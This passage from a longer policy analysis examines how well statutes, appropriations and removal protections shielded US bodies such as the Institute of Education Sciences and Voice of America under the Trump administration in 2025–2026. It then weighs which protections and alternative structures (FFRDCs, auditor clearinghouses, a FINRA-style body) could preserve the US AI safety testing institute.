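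The New Deal figures give another reason to doubt that statutes help organisations survive. Legal origin had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for differences in structure, purpose and political conditions, although organisations that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average and the others lasted 23. Expiry dates had no clear effect either. Eleven of the organisations had a sunset clause or something similar, and some long outlived it.

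### What carries over to Britain

Statistical research on why agencies end has used American data, according to Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who study the termination of British public bodies. Its results may not apply to Britain, where a government with a Commons majority can change the law far more easily than a president can. Lewis cites an argument by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell that legal design is a poor way to bind later governments in a two-party parliamentary system. Politicians there do better to deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them, so that a successor would lose support by taking them away. If this argument is right, the statutory footing that Peter Kyle promised in 2024 would have protected the UK institute less than a similar law would protect its American counterpart.

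Greasley and Hanretty also distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy. Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT without ending its policies.

### A three-year-old body without a statute

The American findings give several reasons to worry about the US institute. The executive created it under a Democratic president, and since January 2025 Republicans have held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Lewis estimates that the hazard is a little over three times as high under a hostile president and unified government as under a friendly president and divided government.

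That doesn't produce a forecast, because Lewis's method estimates how much each factor multiplies the risk but not the underlying risk. If a body like the institute would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, its present risk is about 3 per cent, but if the underlying risk is 3 per cent, its present risk is about 10 per cent. None of these studies shows which underlying risk is right for a small office that tests AI models, and the agency data behind Lewis's estimates end in 1997.

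The estimates are more useful for comparing situations. Unified government will end when the Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and on Lewis's figures that would roughly halve the institute's risk. Codification might halve it again, or reduce it by rather less if the bill's 29–0 committee vote means that Congress would protect the institute anyway. The bill's five-year limit would not necessarily end the institute, since some New Deal organisations outlived their own limits.

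The findings on closeness to the president are harder to use because they changed when Boin and his colleagues measured closeness differently. In one analysis, closeness protected New Deal organisations for a little over four years and then became a liability. If that pattern held, a move towards the White House would help the institute for about another year.

These estimates cover only formal termination, so they would miss most of the institute's troubles in 2026. Carpenter and Lewis recognise that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead while it still exists in law, but they left such cases out, partly because they thought them rare and partly because formal closure often follows.

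The institute will be just over five years old when the next presidential term begins in January 2029, close to the age at which the unadjusted risk of termination was highest in Carpenter and Lewis's data. If a Democrat wins, the president will again come from the party that founded the institute, which was associated with a lower risk in Lewis's data.

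## Whether statutes and appropriations still constrain a president

Lewis's estimate that a statute halves an agency's risk of closure comes from agencies created before 1998. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump tried to shrink or dismantle several bodies that Congress had created by law and was still funding. These cases are the most recent test of whether the law protects an institution.

### How the Impoundment Control Act works

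Impoundment became a serious dispute under Richard Nixon, who repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. As Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains, a president who wants to cancel spending under the act must send Congress a message proposing a "rescission", and may then freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session. A bill approving the cancellation gets a fast-track vote that senators can't filibuster. If Congress doesn't pass one, the administration has to release the money.

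This procedure worked as intended in 2025, when Trump proposed cancelling $9.4 billion and Congress approved most of it in July. No president had used the act to win a rescission bill since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

The act has a gap, though. Many appropriations expire at the end of a fiscal year, on September 30. If the president sends his message in late August or September, the money can expire before the 45 days are up. Normally the president would have to release the money if Congress didn't act, but in this case Congress's inaction lets him cancel it. Budget experts call this a pocket rescission.

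Trump attempted a pocket rescission of $4.9 billion in foreign aid on August 28, 2025, including $3.2 billion for international development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid*. No president had tried one for nearly fifty years. He attempted another on September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and after the House had left Washington until November. The second covered $810 million in 11 accounts, including about $567 million for refugees and other new arrivals, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

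GAO, Congress's audit agency, replied within four days. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that the act lets a president withhold money only temporarily, and that he must release it unless Congress passes a rescission. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called GAO "hyper partisan". Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* defends the practice and describes the 2025 freeze as temporary while Congress considered the request. That was accurate on the day Trump sent the message, but the administration cannot release money after it expires.

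### Who can sue

The Supreme Court let the 2025 pocket rescission go ahead without deciding whether it was legal. Freking reports in *Watchdog says Trump can’t cancel $800M in spending approved by Congress* that the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in that decision. The 2026 message mostly concerned domestic programmes, so the administration may find it harder to defend. Hours before the money expired, a federal judge delayed the deadline for $56 million of housing support, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. That was about 7 per cent of the total.

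The foreign aid cases raised the more basic question of whether anyone outside the government can enforce the act. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and his administration then began to scale back USAID, the main foreign aid agency. Two non-profits sued, and a district judge ordered the government to release nearly $2 billion. An appeals court lifted the judge's injunction by two votes to one, holding that the non-profits had no right to bring their claims and that only GAO could challenge the withholding, as TRT World's *US appeals court allows Trump to cut billions in foreign aid* reports. The court did not decide whether the freeze was constitutional. In a suit over the mass termination of foreign aid grants and contracts, however, a judge dismissed three claims and let 15 proceed, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

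GAO has the power to sue but had not used it by September 2026, although it had found several violations by then, including one at the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small grant-making agency. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) relied on court records and public spending data because the agency did not answer GAO's questions. In October 2026 GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld $78 million from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which studies patient safety. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* quotes a lobbyist for health researchers who said the agency had not issued a new research grant in 18 months.

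Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, attributed GAO's caution to its having only an acting head, who she said was understandably wary of suing "without direct congressional approval". In October the White House suggested Vought's deputy as a permanent head, according to a headline that fedbudgetguy collected. If he got the job, someone who had helped run the budget office that GAO accuses would lead the only office that can clearly enforce the act.

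People who lose a grant may have another way to sue, by arguing that the agency broke the law that created the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency cancelled grants from a $20 billion clean energy fund that Congress had created in 2022. In August 2026, six of the ten judges on the full appeals court in Washington agreed that the cancellation was probably illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026). The court put its decision on hold for several days to let the agency ask the Supreme Court to step in. By then the recipients had gone more than a year without the money, and Congress had repealed part of the law behind the fund.

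Two more interim Supreme Court orders in 2025 favoured the administration. In April the Court suspended an order to reinstate dismissed probationary employees. In August it let the government cut nearly $800 million in health research grants while the lawsuits continued. These orders did not finally decide whether the cuts were legal, but a laboratory that loses its grant in August may dismiss its staff long before a final judgment.

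### The Institute of Education Sciences

The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, had much stronger legal protection than the US AI institute has. The Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002 created it and requires it to have four national centers. Congress also requires it to publish a yearly report, *The Condition of Education*, and gives it nearly $800 million a year.

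The institute still went from 192 employees to 22 between January 2025 and January 2026, mostly through layoffs in March 2025, according to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*. The center that produces education statistics went from 104 employees to 12. Starting in February 2025, the department also terminated 108 contracts without consulting the institute's acting director.

The department could claim to be following the law because the statute lists duties but doesn't set a number of staff. In February 2025 the department's staff listed 166 employees whose jobs included legally required work, according to Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026). In March the department decided 20 were enough. It later found it lacked people with advanced statistical skills, rehired at least seven of those it had laid off, and advertised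 at least 12 more jobs. It had already paid the seven about $300,000 in severance.

The institute kept doing some of its required work. It published the 2025 edition of *The Condition of Education* 11 months late and the 2026 edition on time, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*. Two of its centers opened no new grant competitions for 17 months. A department spokeswoman said GAO had ignored the institute's successes and that its new hiring showed "disciplined, agile management". GAO estimated the cuts had saved $33 million in salaries and benefits and cost $19 million in severance, paid leave and other expenses.

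A federal judge, Stephanie Gallagher, ruled for the government on November 18, 2026, twenty months after the layoffs. She did so even though the government's only written explanation from the time was a one-page organisation chart with the positions to be cut in red, which she called "quite literally a paper-thin" record. The plaintiffs lacked legal standing because they had not shown that the order they sought would remedy their harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* (2026).

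At the end of 2026, the institute still existed, with its four centers and most of its legal duties unchanged. Lewis's method would count it as a surviving agency, although in September two people were doing five of its six leadership jobs.

### Voice of America

Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, is not a technical body, but its case is useful because Congress gave it more specific protection. Under a law enacted in 2021, nobody can remove its director without an advisory board's approval. The purpose was to keep politicians from controlling its journalism, much as one might want to keep them from controlling a testing body's results.

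In March 2025 Trump ordered cuts to Voice of America's parent, the US Agency for Global Media, "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law". Kari Lake, whom he had picked to run the broadcaster, put its whole workforce on leave. She later acted as the agency's chief executive and ordered mass layoffs. *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs* (Stelter, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ruled she had held that role unlawfully and declared the layoffs void. Lake said the agency would appeal.

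Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, also won. Officials tried to fire him in August 2025 after he refused a transfer to North Carolina. Trump had already dismissed six of the advisory board's seven members, so the board could not approve the firing. An appeals court unanimously ruled the attempt illegal and upheld the limit on removing him, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

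These clear legal victories did not undo a year in which the broadcaster had been almost silent, but they do suggest that a specific rule is easier to enforce than a general duty. A judge can tell whether an official was allowed to run an agency or whether a board approved a dismissal, but would find it much harder to decide how many statisticians an education institute needs. The staff who lost their jobs could also sue over an order that directly affected them.

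### Removing officials

A director's protection from dismissal may not last, because the Supreme Court has greatly widened the president's power to remove officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 that Congress cannot limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. Since 1935 the Court had let Congress require a good reason for removing them, such as neglect of duty. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him.

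The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but it casts doubt on similar removal protections at dozens of other commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

The Court left open two questions that matter for technical bodies. It did not fully define executive power, but the examples it gave were issuing regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name. A research institute that only tests and publishes does none of these. The Court also did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency or department. The director of a laboratory or testing center inside a department would probably be an inferior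 officer, if an officer at all.

Congress can also limit a president's influence by requiring the Senate to confirm a director, or by requiring an agency to follow a set procedure before it acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this sort. A rule about when a body must publish its results would therefore be legally more secure than a rule about when a president may fire its head, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

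### Whether the money was spent

Congress still formally decides how much each body gets, and it has often refused the cuts Trump asked for. In February 2026 he signed a budget that gave Voice of America's parent agency half a billion dollars more than Lake had requested. For 2027, House appropriators proposed more than the president requested for the Office of Science and NIST's manufacturing programme, but less than he requested for nuclear weapons.

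After Congress appropriates money, agencies cannot spend it until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) "apportions" it, or releases it to them. Under earlier presidents this nearly always took no more than six weeks, according to *White House Blocks $2 Billion for Education* (Lieberman, 2026). In 2026, 13 education programmes waited more than six months for their full amounts, while the Education Department said it was reviewing every dollar instead of spending "on autopilot". OMB can therefore hold money back for most of a year without sending Congress a rescission message.

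During Trump's first presidency, the education institute never had more than 3 per cent of a year's appropriation left when two months remained of the 24 in which it could spend the money, according to Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms* (2026). In late August 2026, it still had about $180 million of its $768 million for 2025, with five weeks left to spend it.

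Education and transparency groups had sued over the withheld money in June. In September a judge told the institute to spend the rest by the end of the month, and by September 28 only $3.5 million remained, according to Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026). It took a lawsuit to enforce the appropriation, and money spent in a rush may do less good than money spent over two years by a full staff.

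When fiscal year 2027 began in October, the institute had $687 million left of its 2026 appropriation of about $790 million, compared with $510 million left from the 2025 appropriation a year earlier. On November 24, OMB was still withholding more than $450 million. The institute could still spend the money, which doesn't expire until September 30, 2027. A judge has yet to rule on whether the withholding was legal.

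Congress had also made some changes easier by passing a stopgap budget in March 2025 that did not set an amount for every programme. Lieberman (2026) found in *Trump Sidestepped Congress on More Than $1 Billion in Ed. Spending* that the Education Department then moved more than $700 million between funding streams. For example, the department took all $90 million from a teacher training programme and gave it to American history and civics.

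The national laboratories seem to have avoided the worst of this so far. Research spending at federally funded research centres held steady overall in fiscal year 2025, which suggests that most of their money arrived. But the Energy Department's own workforce shrank by about 25 per cent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Spent $235 Million Paying Energy Department Staff Not To Work* (2026). More than 3,000 of its 15,791 employees joined a programme that paid them to stay at home until they left. The department's founding statute did not prevent these cuts, and most laboratory staff were not affected because they work for contractors.

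### Delay or neglect by Congress

The table compares four cases.

| Body or programme | Legal protection | What the administration did | Main court rulings | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Education Sciences | 2002 statute; yearly funding | Cut about 90% of staff; withheld money | Challenge to layoffs failed; judge pressed institute to spend 2025 money | Open with a very small staff; over $450 million withheld |
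| Voice of America | 2021 limit on removing director; yearly funding | Put staff on leave; tried to fire director | Layoffs void; firing illegal | Open; its future still in dispute |
| Foreign aid | Yearly funding | Froze payments; let $4.9 billion expire | Non-profits could not enforce the withheld spending | Other claims continuing |
| Clean energy grants | 2022 statute | Cancelled grants | Cancellation probably illegal | Ruling on hold in August |

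The law may now delay a determined president more than it stops him. The staff laid off from the education institute had been gone for twenty months when the judge ruled, and the foreign aid expired while the courts were still deciding who could sue. But delay can help, because a body that keeps its statute and some of its money for two years may get a friendlier Congress before it closes, and a friendlier president if it lasts four.

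The other reading is that the law failed mainly where Congress did not defend the body. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* quotes Politico's report that Republican leaders rejected a proposal to ban rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. After the 2026 message, two Democratic senators tried to pass a bill to cancel it and ban requests within 90 days of a funding deadline, but Ron Johnson, the Republican chair of the Budget Committee, blocked the bill. Cato blames Congress more than the president, because legislators have known about pocket rescissions for decades and have never amended the act.

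The education institute is a difficult case for this second reading. Congress kept funding it at about the same level, which would normally count as defending it. One could reply that Congress funded the institute but did little to make the administration run it. In November 2026, Senate Republicans again proposed level funding, but they also proposed taking back $20 million meant for staff salaries. Their committee report only "encourages" the department to do better on late spending. The reply is fair, but anyone who uses it has to say in advance what would count as a real defence. Otherwise, they can say that Congress didn't try hard enough whenever an institution suffers.

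The evidence best fits a combination of the two readings. Courts were most useful when Congress had written a precise rule or a spending deadline and someone could sue in time, but they did least to protect staff whose numbers no law had fixed. These cases drew attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often presidents obey the law. They do show that a statute and a full appropriation no longer guarantee that a research body can do its work.

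### The new Democratic majorities

From January 2027 the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and write the first drafts of the spending bills. They will not have the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto on their own, and they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate.

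The spending bills probably give the Democrats the most power, because the president needs some version of those bills. Representative Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires. Congress could attach such a rule to a spending bill or give agencies longer to spend their money, since a pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. But the current stopgap budget runs out on December 11, and if the outgoing Congress finishes the 2027 bills before it leaves, the Democrats will have to wait for the next set.

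A new rule might not be enough to limit the administration's control over spending. Congress put dozens of provisions meant to do that in the 2026 budget, and OMB's spokeswoman replied that none of the office's powers had been "compromised". If OMB ignores a rule, someone has to sue to enforce it. The new majorities could give GAO the political backing that Collins said its acting head was waiting for, and a Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm a permanent head whom it expected to protect the White House. A lawsuit by GAO would also give the Supreme Court a chance to decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. The administration could win, which would leave presidents of both parties freer to ignore a budget they had signed.

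## Which of the laboratories' protections an AI testing body could have

A government that wanted an AI testing body to last could try to give it the protections that people think saved the laboratories. The table estimates what each protection would have done on its own in six recent troubles at the AI institutes, five at the US institute and one at its British counterpart. A dash means the protection would probably have made no difference. "Statute" means a law like H.R. 9363, the codification bill. A "protected director" has a fixed term, and the government can dismiss them only for a good reason.

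| Event | Statute | Protected director | Duty to publish | Multi-year money | Contractor or FFRDC | Sites in several regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Prevented | – | – | – | – | – |
| Director removed within days | – | Delayed | – | – | Delayed | – |
| Halt to publication | – | Delayed | Partly prevented | – | – | – |
| Staff drawn into the White House | – | – | – | – | Delayed | – |
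| Budget of $10 million | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Parent department abolished (UK) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Thirty of the table's 36 cells are dashes, largely because most of these protections make a body harder to close and neither government tried to close its institute.

### Names and directors

A statute would have kept the institute's name, but the name may not have mattered much. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the administration was considering that new name, and that an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. By May 2026 the renamed center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A law that fixed the institute's duties but not its name would have protected it nearly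 as well.

Losing a director did more harm. Collin Burns had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The next candidate from an AI company will probably hesitate to do the same. A rule against dismissal without good reason might have let Burns sue, as the director of Voice of America did. But the rule might apply only after a director had formally taken office, and Burns was reportedly still onboarding.

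The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress can still protect officials at this level. A law could instead require the government to hear a director's side before firing them. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court ruled that Trump's administration had failed to do this when it fired a Federal Reserve governor. But the Court treats the Federal Reserve as a special case, and a hearing would probably delay a director's firing by only weeks or months.

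A fixed term also protects a bad director, including one whom a hostile president appointed just before leaving office. It doesn't help when the post is empty, as it has been at the US institute since July 2026. A rule making the institute's most senior scientist the acting head might have helped more, because the current acting head also has to run NIST.

### Publishing results

The case for "partly prevented" rests on the Institute of Education Sciences, which lost most of its staff but still published its required yearly report, though late. A deadline for publishing test results would probably have had a similar effect. A protected director could also have refused the instruction to stop, but the administration had just chosen the director at the time, Chris Fall, and he might have agreed with the instruction.

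A general duty to publish would hardly override the June 2026 executive order, which classified the cyber tests. Such a duty might also make some companies less willing to cooperate with the institute. According to NIST, developers often give the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a company might stop doing this if it knew that every result would be published.

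The British record suggests that companies will accept a good deal of publicity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on several of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that its American counterpart found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A law could also require the institute to publish its conclusions but let it withhold anything that would help an attacker.

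Another option is to let partners publish. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the company's first test from a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An instruction to the institute would not directly bind such a partner. But a partner can publish a test without telling the public which models fail it, and Scale may be reluctant to name them because it does business with AI developers.

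### Influence and money

Officials can reassign federal employees to the White House fairly easily, but they would need a contractor's cooperation to borrow its staff. It is less clear that such reassignments should be prevented. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested one of them only days earlier. Its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people with influence over the president. Testers who never speak to those people may stay independent but have their findings ignored.

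The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, has published a plan by one of its fellows to bring the testers closer to the White House. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes making the institute's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to send warnings directly to the National Security Council. This seems compatible with independence if the White House receives the advice but has no say over what the institute publishes.

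None of the six protections would have increased the institute's budget. Multi-year funding helps when a White House releases funds late or lets them expire, but guaranteeing the institute's $10 million a year for five years would not raise the yearly amount. The institute already has some money from outside its yearly budget, through a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer therefore puts the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

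The fellow's plan would cost far more, at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing centre secure enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the models. Congress would authorize the enlarged institute for five years and fund it through its own multi-year budget line. The Government Accountability Office would review it after three years, and its core functions would later become permanent. Starting with a fixed term is a reasonable answer to people who object to permanent bodies, but Congress would have to agree to spend at least six times as much on the institute as it does now.

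Spreading staff across several sites would not protect a body this small. A hundred people in five cities would be only 20 in each, and the Bureau of Mines closed even with about 100 at each site.

The last row of the table is all dashes because the UK institute survived its department's abolition intact. If the institute had been set up by statute, the government would probably have needed only an order to transfer its legal functions. The Commerce Department's own statute would protect the US institute from the abolition of its department.

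### An FFRDC for AI

The most detailed plan for copying the laboratories is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC, mainly to offer higher pay. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap, and they pay senior researchers at least five times as much.

The smaller version of the plan would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan's example for the larger version is the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Even the smaller version would cost more than the US institute does now, so Congress would have to provide more money before anyone had the protection of a contract.

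To set up such a centre, the department would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and an office in the White House budget agency would review the plan. Recent centres took about 18 months from the first notice. If the department began in January 2027, the centre might open in mid-2028, half a year before the next president takes office. Its first agreement could last five years, which would outlast that president's first term, though the department could end it sooner.

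An FFRDC could not simply replace the institute, because the rules require a sponsor with enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists would give the existing institute that job. If a later administration cut the institute's expert staff, the contractor would keep its own, but the government would have fewer people able to judge the contractor's work.

A second plan, proposed by a fellow in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, would have the Pentagon pay existing defence research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to do the testing. The fellow objects that under the June order the National Security Agency both helps to set the cyber tests and decides which models count as dangerous. The fellow suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50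 million a year after that, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first.

This would be quicker, since the centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts. AI companies do not pay them, so they have no obvious reason to please a developer. The plan would separate testing from the final decision, which the agency's director would still make. The reports would be classified, so the public would learn no more than it does now. The fellow passes over the US institute because its budget is tiny and it is not a national security body.

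### Testing inside an existing laboratory

A testing unit inside a large laboratory could share the protection that the laboratory gets from its thousands of jobs and, at the weapons laboratories, from its nuclear work. The National Nuclear Security Administration already leads part of the government's testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to another Federation of American Scientists memo.

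Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the whole institute to the Energy, War or State Department. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting business could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security. But it also has computing agreements with AI companies and wants their help with the Genesis Mission, so it might not welcome a report that embarrassed one of them.

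An AI testing unit inside a large laboratory could also disappear even if the laboratory survived. Senators who fight to keep Los Alamos open may not notice if its director moves 50 AI testers to other work.

In July 2026 a NIST division separate from the AI safety institute began its own AI testing programme, which lets researchers try their models on data the models have not seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not duplicate the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks. But having more divisions that can test AI makes it easier for an administration to drop one and say that government testing continues.

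### Clearinghouses and industry bodies

Other proposals would take most of the testing out of the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (September 28, 2026), argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including the one that lets the president dismiss Federal Trade Commission members, have made neutral oversight by government agencies much harder. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. AI companies that opted in would pay for the system through fees.

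Today companies test their own models or choose who does, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Assigning auditors would largely remove that reason. It would also spread the testers across several private firms, so a president could not dismiss them all or furlough them in a budget dispute. But the clearinghouse would be about as exposed as the US institute, because an administration could replace its head or change its rules. Since the fees are voluntary, a company that disliked its audit could also stop paying.

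The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft package from which H.R. 9363 came, included a related proposal. According to Transformer, one section would have moved the institute out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and authorized it to license auditors. Leading developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI body with compulsory membership, modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have proposed something similar for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped to develop his own version. In Thomas's design, a charge on companies that provide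 computing power would fund the body, so it would not need a yearly appropriation. The body could pay its engineers about $1 million a year. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

On paper, this would protect against a change of president better than any other proposal. The supervisor would be an enlarged version of the US institute, separate from NIST, and Thomas accepts that any supervisor will now be under the president's control. It could veto new board members and would have to approve the budget and every rule. The proposal can't drop the approval of rules, because courts do not allow a private body's rules to take effect without the government's approval. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, still objects to the FINRA model on constitutional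 grounds.

An industry body would also have reasons to withhold a bad result. Like the clearinghouse, it would need a duty to publish at least as much as a government institute does.

### Institutes in other countries

The European Union's AI Office has a legal position rather like that of the national laboratories. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted later that year, gives the Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers. The Commission could reorganise the office, but those powers would stay in law until the European Parliament and the member states changed the act. The Commission presidency has not yet changed hands during the office's existence, because Ursula von der Leyen began a second term in December 2024.

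South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute and stayed open when the presidency changed parties in June 2025. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to run such an institute. The change of president was a mild test of whether the institute could survive a new government, because the new president's party already held a majority in parliament when parliament passed the act.

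Japan and Canada each founded an institute in 2024 without a statute. Japan's belongs to a government agency that promotes information technology. By the end of 2025 it had survived two changes of prime minister, both within the same ruling party. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, but both are Liberals. None of these four bodies has yet been under a new government that disliked it, so their histories don't show which legal basis works best.

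### Who else could defend a small body

A body of about a hundred people will never be one of the largest local employers, so its defenders would have to value its work rather than the jobs it provides. AI companies are the most obvious candidates. All five leading American developers have agreed to let the US institute test their models before release, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money. The companies probably want predictable treatment in return. After the export controls of June 2026, a company might well prefer routine tests by scientists to sudden orders from the White House.

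Companies may also want the institute to help them sell their products. NIST runs a consortium of outside organisations, originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and invited new members, and the consortium's work now includes promoting American AI technology. A body that relies on companies for access to models and for political support will find it hard to publish a result that hurts them all.

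Security agencies have more influence with a president. Their experts already take part in some of the institute's evaluations and give feedback through a joint task force, according to NIST. They could truthfully say they need its work. In return, they would want secrecy and a say in what it tests. They might also prefer to do the work themselves, as the National Security Agency now does for cyberattacks.

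Federal buyers may be a better ally than either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, has arranged for the institute to help it evaluate AI models for federal use. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Buyers want quick, practical tests, which might crowd out slower research on rare dangers. But they have no reason to want flattering results for a product they will have to use, and every department has them.

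State governments could use the institute's results to enforce their own AI laws, such as those in California and New York. They would probably want findings that stand up in court and a promise that federal testing would not be used to justify overriding state law. That promise would put them at odds with the many companies that want one set of national rules. States do not vote on the institute's budget, but their attorneys general can object loudly in public, as they did over nuclear waste in 1999.

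Foreign partners would want access to American models and a share of the findings. The UK institute can offer a larger technical staff in exchange, and it has already assessed a Chinese model with its American counterpart. But British ministers have little influence over American budgets, and the White House's request that companies withhold new models from the UK institute suggests that Washington may give little weight to its foreign partners' interests.
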